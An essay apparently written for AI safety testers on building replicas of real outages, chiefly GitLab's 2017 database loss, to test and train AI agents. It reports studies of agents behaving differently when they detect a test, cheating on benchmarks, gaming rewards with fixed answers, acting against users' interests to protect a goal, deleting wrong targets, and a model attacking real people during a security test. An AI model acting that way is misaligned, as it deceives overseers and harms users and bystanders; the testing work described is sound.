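If the sources support a condition but not an exact value, the builder can choose a value that meets the condition and state the condition in the record. For example, nobody outside GitLab knows which filesystem db1 had, but GitLab found 4.5 GB left, which shows that the filesystem deleted files quickly. The builder can use storage that is fast enough and say so in the record. Similarly, for the DynamoDB outage, the builder can set a long enough delay and cite AWS's description of the delay.

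When the problem lies in a step the builder added, redesigning the safe action is better than adjusting the sandbox around it. The GitLab script can stop copying db2's old data to a spare disk. To keep db2 from falling behind again, the script can also use an option, described in PostgreSQL's manual, that makes pg_basebackup collect the log over a second connection while it copies. PostgreSQL 9.6 already had this option, so an engineer at GitLab could have used it.

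A redesigned action must reach the same goal, and the builder must use it in every variant, not only in those that failed. If the safe action works only with that option, the replica shows that a safe way to restore db2 existed, but not that the command GitLab's engineers were running would have worked.

Sometimes the builder has to rebuild the part that produces the failure, and can easily get it wrong. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) began with ChatGPT's translation of Younas's model. The translation treated an Enactor's work as a single uninterruptible step, and no race appeared. Dividing the work into three steps (receiving a plan, applying it and deleting old plans) exposed the race. Younas had fixed the bug in his own model by making the same work uninterruptible, so ChatGPT had in effect built the repaired system.

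No choice of delay or number of Enactors would have made that first translation fail. If a replica doesn't reproduce the outage at any values, the builder should look for steps that the replica merges or puts in a fixed order. A model checker helps because it tries every possible order of steps, including ones that might not occur in a thousand ordinary runs. It shows that a sequence is possible but not how likely it is. The builder can then add pauses to the replica to force that sequence.

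The last option is to discard the replica, which is the right choice when the outcome depends on the mechanism itself and no source describes it. If AWS had disclosed only a fault in its DNS automation, a builder would have had to invent how the Enactors worked, and the replica would have demonstrated the builder's own bug. The builder should keep the record of the failed attempt so someone with a better source can start from it.

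### Narrowing the ranges, and testing again

Builders should change a range only if they can cite a reason that would have been just as good had every variant reproduced the outage. GitLab's figure of 4.5 GB meets that standard for the speed of deletion. The fact that the safe action needs more space does not justify removing 20 GB from the list of spare disks. Removing it would be the easiest way to make the GitLab replica pass, because every failure from a full disk would disappear, but the builder would have learned nothing about GitLab. The record should show the old range beside the new one.

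After a repair, the tester should rerun the variants that failed to see whether the repair works. Those runs can't count towards the new reproduction rate, because the builder chose the repair to fit them. The tester should measure the new rate on freshly drawn variants, with both actions and the controls, because a change to the safe action can have other effects. For example, collecting the log over a second connection uses up another of db1's replication connections.

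Repeated rounds of repair also give a bad replica more chances to pass by luck. Suppose 5% of combinations fail, and the builder makes three repairs that achieve nothing and draws 59 new variants after each. The chance that at least one round shows no failures is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single round. The record should therefore include every round, not only the last.

### A one-page record

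The record below is for the GitLab replica after two rounds of testing. The ranges are based on the ledger, but all the results are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Outage | GitLab.com, 31 January 2017: loss of the primary database and failure of the standard restore |
| Sources | GitLab's postmortem and its post of 1 February; PostgreSQL's manuals and release notes |
| Harmful action | Delete the data directory on db1 and stop after two seconds |
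| Safe action | Clear the data directory on db2, run pg_basebackup and wait until db2 is replicating steadily |
| Details varied, with ranges | PostgreSQL 9.6.0 or 9.6.1; ext4 or XFS on db1; database of 3, 10 or 30 GB; 0, 64 or 255 old log files kept; 0.1, 0.4 or 1.1 MB of log written per second; backup server named app-01, worker01 or app7; backups deleted after 1, 7 or 30 days; 2, 10 or 20 application servers |
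| Varied in round 1 only | Spare disk of 20, 50 or 100 GB |
| Round 1 | 20 of 59 random variants reproduced (34%; 95% interval 23% to 47%). The spare disk filled up in 7, db2 fell behind again in 29, and most of db1's data survived in 10. Seven variants had two of these problems |
| Repairs | Removed the copy to a spare disk, which GitLab never mentioned; made pg_basebackup collect the log while copying; gave db1 faster storage |
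| Round 2 | 61 new random variants, of which 2 did not build, both with 20 application servers and a 30 GB database. The other 59 all reproduced |
| Controls in round 2 | With no action, the site stayed up and db2 stayed out of replication in all 59. With pg_dump 9.6, the standard restore worked in all 59 |
| Condition | db1 loses at least 98% of its data within two seconds. Support: GitLab reported about 4.5 GB left of around 300 GB |
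| Verdict | Reproduces under a condition the sources support. Within these ranges and this structure, fewer than 5% of combinations fail, with 95% confidence |
| Left unvaried | Containers instead of virtual machines; copying time held at 50 minutes for every database size; the order of events before the deletion; replication connections free when the safe action starts, although GitLab ran out of them; a substitute for the mail server that rejected the error emails |

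## Details that change the agent's behaviour and not the outage

Scripted runs show whether a replica still fails, and can still be repaired safely, when its invented details change, but not what an AI agent would do in it. An agent reads the command prompt, the file names and any notes in the home directory before it decides what to do, so the tester has to run the agent in several variants of the replica to find out whether it would repeat GitLab's mistake.

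A detail can matter in one kind of run and not in the other:

| Invented detail of a GitLab replica | Effect on the scripted actions | Possible effect on an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filesystem on db1 | Changes how much data survives | Probably none |
| Wording of the command prompt | None | Shows the agent which server it is on, or hides it |
| Old notes and scripts in the home directory | None | Suggest a command, or contain a warning |
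| Size of the database | Can make the safe action fail | A large database may make the agent more careful |

The scripted runs should come first. If a variant's bucket holds a good backup, an agent that deletes db1's data in that variant does little lasting damage, so the tester can't fairly compare that session with one in which the data can't be recovered.

### Twelve factors varied independently

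The best evidence on which details affect an agent comes from Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They built 11 environments in which a language model could do something its users wouldn't approve of. In one, a spam filter could mark a security alert about an AI system as spam. In another, an assistant that picked out important messages for a chief executive could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

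The researchers varied 12 factors in these environments, drawing the value of each factor at random and independently of the others. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, an average of about 2,500 for each pairing of a model with an environment. They then fitted a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here p is the probability of the unsanctioned action, b is a starting level for the model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current value. The odds are p / (1 − p). Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

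| Factor | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal instruction | Whether the model had a stated goal | Among the four largest |
| Goal conflict | Whether the model's goal clashed with what people wanted | Among the four largest, and larger in more capable models |
| Instruction against misaligned behaviour | Five versions | Among the four largest |
| Instruction about independence | Five versions, on acting alone or consulting people | Among the four largest |
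| Filler content | Whether there was much irrelevant material | More in Anthropic's models, less in Meta's, almost no change in Google's, mixed in OpenAI's |
| Tag names | Eight names for the tags around the model's reasoning | Very small |
| Date | Eight calendar dates | No consistent direction |

The incidental details therefore mattered much less than the instructions and the conflict, but the result for filler shows that testing a single model can mislead. Pooling models can mislead too. If filler doubles the odds of harm in one model and halves them in another, pooling the two will hide the effect, although both models respond to it.

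One of the few tag names with a clear effect contained the word "scratchpad". Published alignment tests often use that tag, and some researchers suspected that models had learned to behave differently when it was present. The data supported this suspicion, but the effect was small and appeared only in the most capable quarter of the models.

These results don't settle whether invented details change an agent's behaviour in outage replicas. None of the 11 environments involved repairing servers, and no factor covered hostnames or file names. The regression also has no interaction terms, so it could miss the effect of a filler file that mattered only alongside a particular instruction. The researchers had adjusted the environments until some misbehaviour appeared (the problem of circular analysis), so they are unsure how far the findings apply to more natural settings.

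A tester can still copy the design. Suppose an agent deletes the live database in 10% of sessions, and the tester wants to know whether a different command prompt doubles the odds, to a rate of about 18%. The tester needs about 280 sessions with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. Testing eight such details one at a time, with one alternative each, would take 280 sessions for the baseline and 280 for each change, or 2,520 in total. If the tester instead sets all eight details at random for every session, about 560 sessions are enough, because each value of every detail will appear in about half of them. Several sessions can share a variant, but 560 sessions spread over ten variants provide less information than 560 spread over a hundred.

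### Varying only the instruction

The agent's instruction in an outage replica is an invented detail. Nobody gave GitLab's engineer a written prompt that night, so the builder has to write one. "Get db2 replicating again" leaves more to the agent's judgement than "clear the data directory on db2 and restart the copy".

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested how much the wording matters. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. GitLab's deletion is the model for the tasks that destroy data. Within a family, the environment, the tools and the program that scores the result stay fixed, and only the instruction changes, in three ways:

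- how clearly it states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the target, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" (four levels)
- whether it places the operation on a contained surface or on a shared or production one (two levels)

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in total. The researchers ran five combinations of model and agent software. Depending on the combination, the agent changed something it shouldn't have touched or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Agents changed the wrong object mainly because the target was vague. Mentioning a shared or production system made them only slightly less willing to act.

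Only the wording of the instructions varies within a family, so a consistent difference in the agent's behaviour between two instructions must come from that wording. When several parts of the wording change together, the design can't show which part is responsible. For example, the less clear instructions remove context and add hints that the system is in production, so a change in behaviour could come from either.

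The design can't show how the environment affects the agent either. An agent told to delete "the old one" will choose based on the number and names of the candidates, which are the same in all 32 versions. With different branch names, it might pick the wrong target more or less often. The weak effect of the production warnings is also ambiguous. Agents may ignore such warnings, or they may look around an unchanged environment and find no sign that more is at stake.

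For a replica, the tester can combine the two approaches by writing a few plausible instructions and randomly choosing one for each session, along with the other invented details. The tester can then check whether a hostname matters only when the instruction is vague, which is when an agent is most likely to rely on it.

### Agents that never reach the decision

Counting harmful sessions can mislead about why a detail matters. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, presented a model with the same dilemmas in eight formats, from a question with a one-word answer to a simulated mailbox that the model had to search. In each dilemma, the model could keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. A fictional backstory made the model more likely to refuse. Having it act through a tool instead of answering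 in text made harmful actions more common. Making it discover the facts itself made harmful actions less common, but mostly because the model never reached either choice, not because it refused more often. They tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so these effects may go the other way in other models.

Their analysis splits the harmful-action rate into two parts:

harmful-action rate = share of sessions that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

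Suppose a builder adds 500 filler files to a GitLab replica and runs 100 sessions with them and 100 without. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Without filler | With filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions that reach a decision | 80 | 40 |
| Sessions that delete db1's data | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful-action rate | 20% | 10% |
| Harmful share of decisions | 25% | 25% |

Filler halves the harmful-action rate without making the agent more careful. The agent spends its time reading files and often stops before it has to choose a server. The tester should therefore record whether the agent in each session wiped the live database, repaired db2 safely, or did neither.

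### When the replica looks like a test

An agent may also behave differently because it has worked out that the replica isn't a real system. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), an early study of this ability, reports that a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, although nobody had trained the model to make that distinction.

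What a model has detected often doesn't appear in its answers, so an agent's silence is poor evidence that a replica is convincing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared 200 test prompts with 200 real ones and found that the two could be told apart by the internal activity of every model examined, whatever its size. Yet for each of six models, more than 93.9% of 3,000 answers contained no sign that the model suspected a test.

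The problem is getting worse. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI has described the same trend in its own testing, where stronger models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent tool replies and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). An environment that convinced one generation of models may therefore not convince the next.

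Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

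The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their data, presumably because they took the genuine warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment to check the direction of causation. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

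A newer model may need less information to change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one added line in one environment.

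It is still unclear how much awareness of being tested changes the behaviour of the strongest models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

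A warning file that the builder added to make the replica's db1 look used could have the effect Hsu and Arnesen describe. If the agent takes the file for a planted attack, it may ignore the warning and delete the data. Other details likely to reveal that the system is a replica are customers named user1 to user500, an empty command history, and hundreds of files created in the same minute.

The documented details can also reveal that the environment is a replica. GitLab's outage is famous, and a model trained on the postmortem may recognise db1.cluster.gitlab.com and recall what went wrong. Changing the invented details can't fix this, because every variant keeps the documented ones. The tester can make a few extra copies with a different company name and hostnames, and compare the agent's behaviour in them with its behaviour in the ordinary variants. These copies depart from the sources,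 so their results need a separate line in the record.

### Checking whether a replica is convincing

Before changing any details, the tester should find out whether the agent is reacting to the environment or to the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They logged their own institute's use of Claude Code, a programming agent, had a language model summarise each job, and then ran the same jobs in a simulated environment. Because the jobs matched, any difference a model detected had to come from the environment.

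Models could recognise simulations in Petri, an existing simulator, by their suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies. The researchers therefore rebuilt the simulation around Claude Code's actual tools and pattern of requests. When they showed models a simulated session beside a real one and asked which was the test, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, every model they compared still found the simulated session more test-like than ordinary use, because the better environment couldn't hide how unusual the task was.

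The same comparison works for a replica. The tester gives the agent a routine job in the replica, such as adding a database user, and then the same job on a real server that nobody depends on. The tester then asks the model which session was the test. If the model can't tell, but says the outage repair looks like a test, changing hostnames and filler files probably won't help. The sessions should come from the model under test, as in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which collects new test sessions from each model instead of showing it another model's logs.

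An easier check is to count how often the agent mentions being tested, in the replica and in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a new model, Beam, which mentioned testing about as often in its safety evaluations as in real use, except in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count is not evidence that the replica is realistic, although a high count is still evidence of a problem.

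A harmful session counts even if the agent says the system is simulated. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real, and it frequently attacked even when, asked directly about the same situation, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because an agent that spares db1 after recognising a test might not have spared a real server.

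### Training on variants

A replica can also supply training data, such as demonstrations, which are recorded sessions of an expert or a carefully scripted agent doing the job well. For GitLab, a demonstration would include checking which server the session is on, confirming that it isn't handling live traffic, clearing db2's directory and letting pg_basebackup run through its silent wait.

If every demonstration comes from the baseline, a model could mistake a server called app-01 or a particular note in the home directory for a sign that it should be careful. Replaying the demonstration in many variants makes those details useless as clues, because they change while the right procedure stays the same. The replay has to run the commands again in each variant, using the same role-based scripts as the sensitivity test. Replacing the names in an old transcript would leave file sizes, delays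 and error messages that don't match the new system.

Only variants that reproduce the outage belong in the training set. If an agent learns by trial and error in a variant with a working backup, it may find that wiping db1 and restoring it is a quick way to finish. In a variant where the safe action fails, the agent would learn that careful work isn't rewarded.

For training, some documented details have to change as well. Since db1 is the live server in every GitLab variant, a model could learn never to delete anything on a machine called db1. To prevent this, the builder can make copies in which db2 is the live server, and test both actions in those copies before using them. Demonstrations should also include correct deletions, or the model may learn to refuse all deletions and leave the secondary broken.

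Robotics engineers have for years used a similar method called domain randomisation. When they train a robot's controller in simulation, they randomly vary properties such as friction, lighting and colour so that the controller doesn't depend on one simulator's values. They hope the real world will fall within the range of conditions the controller has already met. Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026), in *Vision*, recommend domain randomisation among other methods for language-model agents, arguing that a model can learn to ignore a detail only if its training data varies that detail. They propose the method but report no experiment. They also warn that synthetic environments can introduce artefacts. This is a serious problem here because if every variant has the same telltale folder or unnaturally tidy database, the agent could learn to be careful only in replicas.

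The tester should keep some variants out of training to see whether the lesson carries over, and should choose them by reserving whole values, such as every variant in which the backup server is named app7. If the variants were split at random, all three possible names for the server would almost certainly appear in both training and testing. Reserving one value of one detail leaves two thirds of the combinations for training. Doing the same for all eight details in the ledger would leave only (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, so the tester should reserve values only for the two or three details that an agent is most likely to notice.

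Even then, the test variants come from the same outage and share its structure. An agent trained on GitLab variants should also be tested on a replica of a different outage, such as Datadog's, where being careful means trying the update on one node first.

### Rerunning an agent's work in altered copies

Hidden variants can also show during training whether an agent's solution is general or works only on the variant it was given. In *EnvLunch*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use this idea to teach small language models to analyse data. A program runs a random sequence of valid operations on a database, such as filtering a table and counting the rows. The agent receives the database and the final result and has to work out a sequence that produces that result.

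The easiest way to cheat is to submit a command that prints the expected result. To prevent this, the researchers rerun the agent's sequence in two or three altered copies of the database that the agent never sees. In each copy they delete 30% of the rows from every table with at least 20 rows, and for one of the two kinds of task they also rescale the numerical measurements. The agent's result must match the original sequence's result in every copy, and the agent's reward depends on the copy with the worst match. The program discards any task whose answer is the same in all the copies, because a command that just prints that answer would pass.

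On 208 tasks kept out of training, the agent scored 28.1 before training and 46.1 after training with altered copies. When trained without the copies, it stopped querying the database and submitted fixed answers, and its score fell to 16.8.

For a GitLab replica, the agent could submit its repair as a script, which the tester runs in hidden variants and in copies where db2 is the live server. A script that clears the directory on db2 without checking which server is live would pass in every ordinary variant but destroy the live database in a swapped copy. A script that first queries PostgreSQL to identify the secondary would pass in both. Scoring by the worst copy suits this task because successful repairs in other copies don't make up for destroying a live database.

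Replaying an agent's commands on another system works only if the agent wrote them as a complete script. An agent that types one command at a time chooses each one after reading the output of the last, so a replay would leave out the decisions the tester wants to judge. The tester has to run such an agent from the start in each variant.

### Whether variants make agents more careful

None of these studies provides direct evidence that training on variants of a replica makes an agent more careful in a system it hasn't seen. EnvLunch's first stage of training used none of the databases in the data-analysis benchmarks. Models that had completed that stage and models that had skipped it then trained on examples from each benchmark, and those that had completed it scored more than 9% higher on average. But the benchmarks measured skill at finding answers, not caution about destructive commands.

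The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it had caused several incidents. The company turned the observed failures into tests and found that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This suggests lessons from rebuilt incidents can carry over. But OpenAI also changed the model's training and monitoring at about the same time, and it didn't compare using one version of each incident with using many.

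A fair experiment would train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of demonstrations, one set recorded entirely in the baseline and the other spread across validated variants. Both models would then work in held-out GitLab variants, in versions with the servers' roles swapped, and in a replica of an unrelated outage. The researchers would count both how often each model caused the outage and how often it finished the repair, because a model that had learned to avoid making changes would rarely cause the outage but would also rarely finish the repair.
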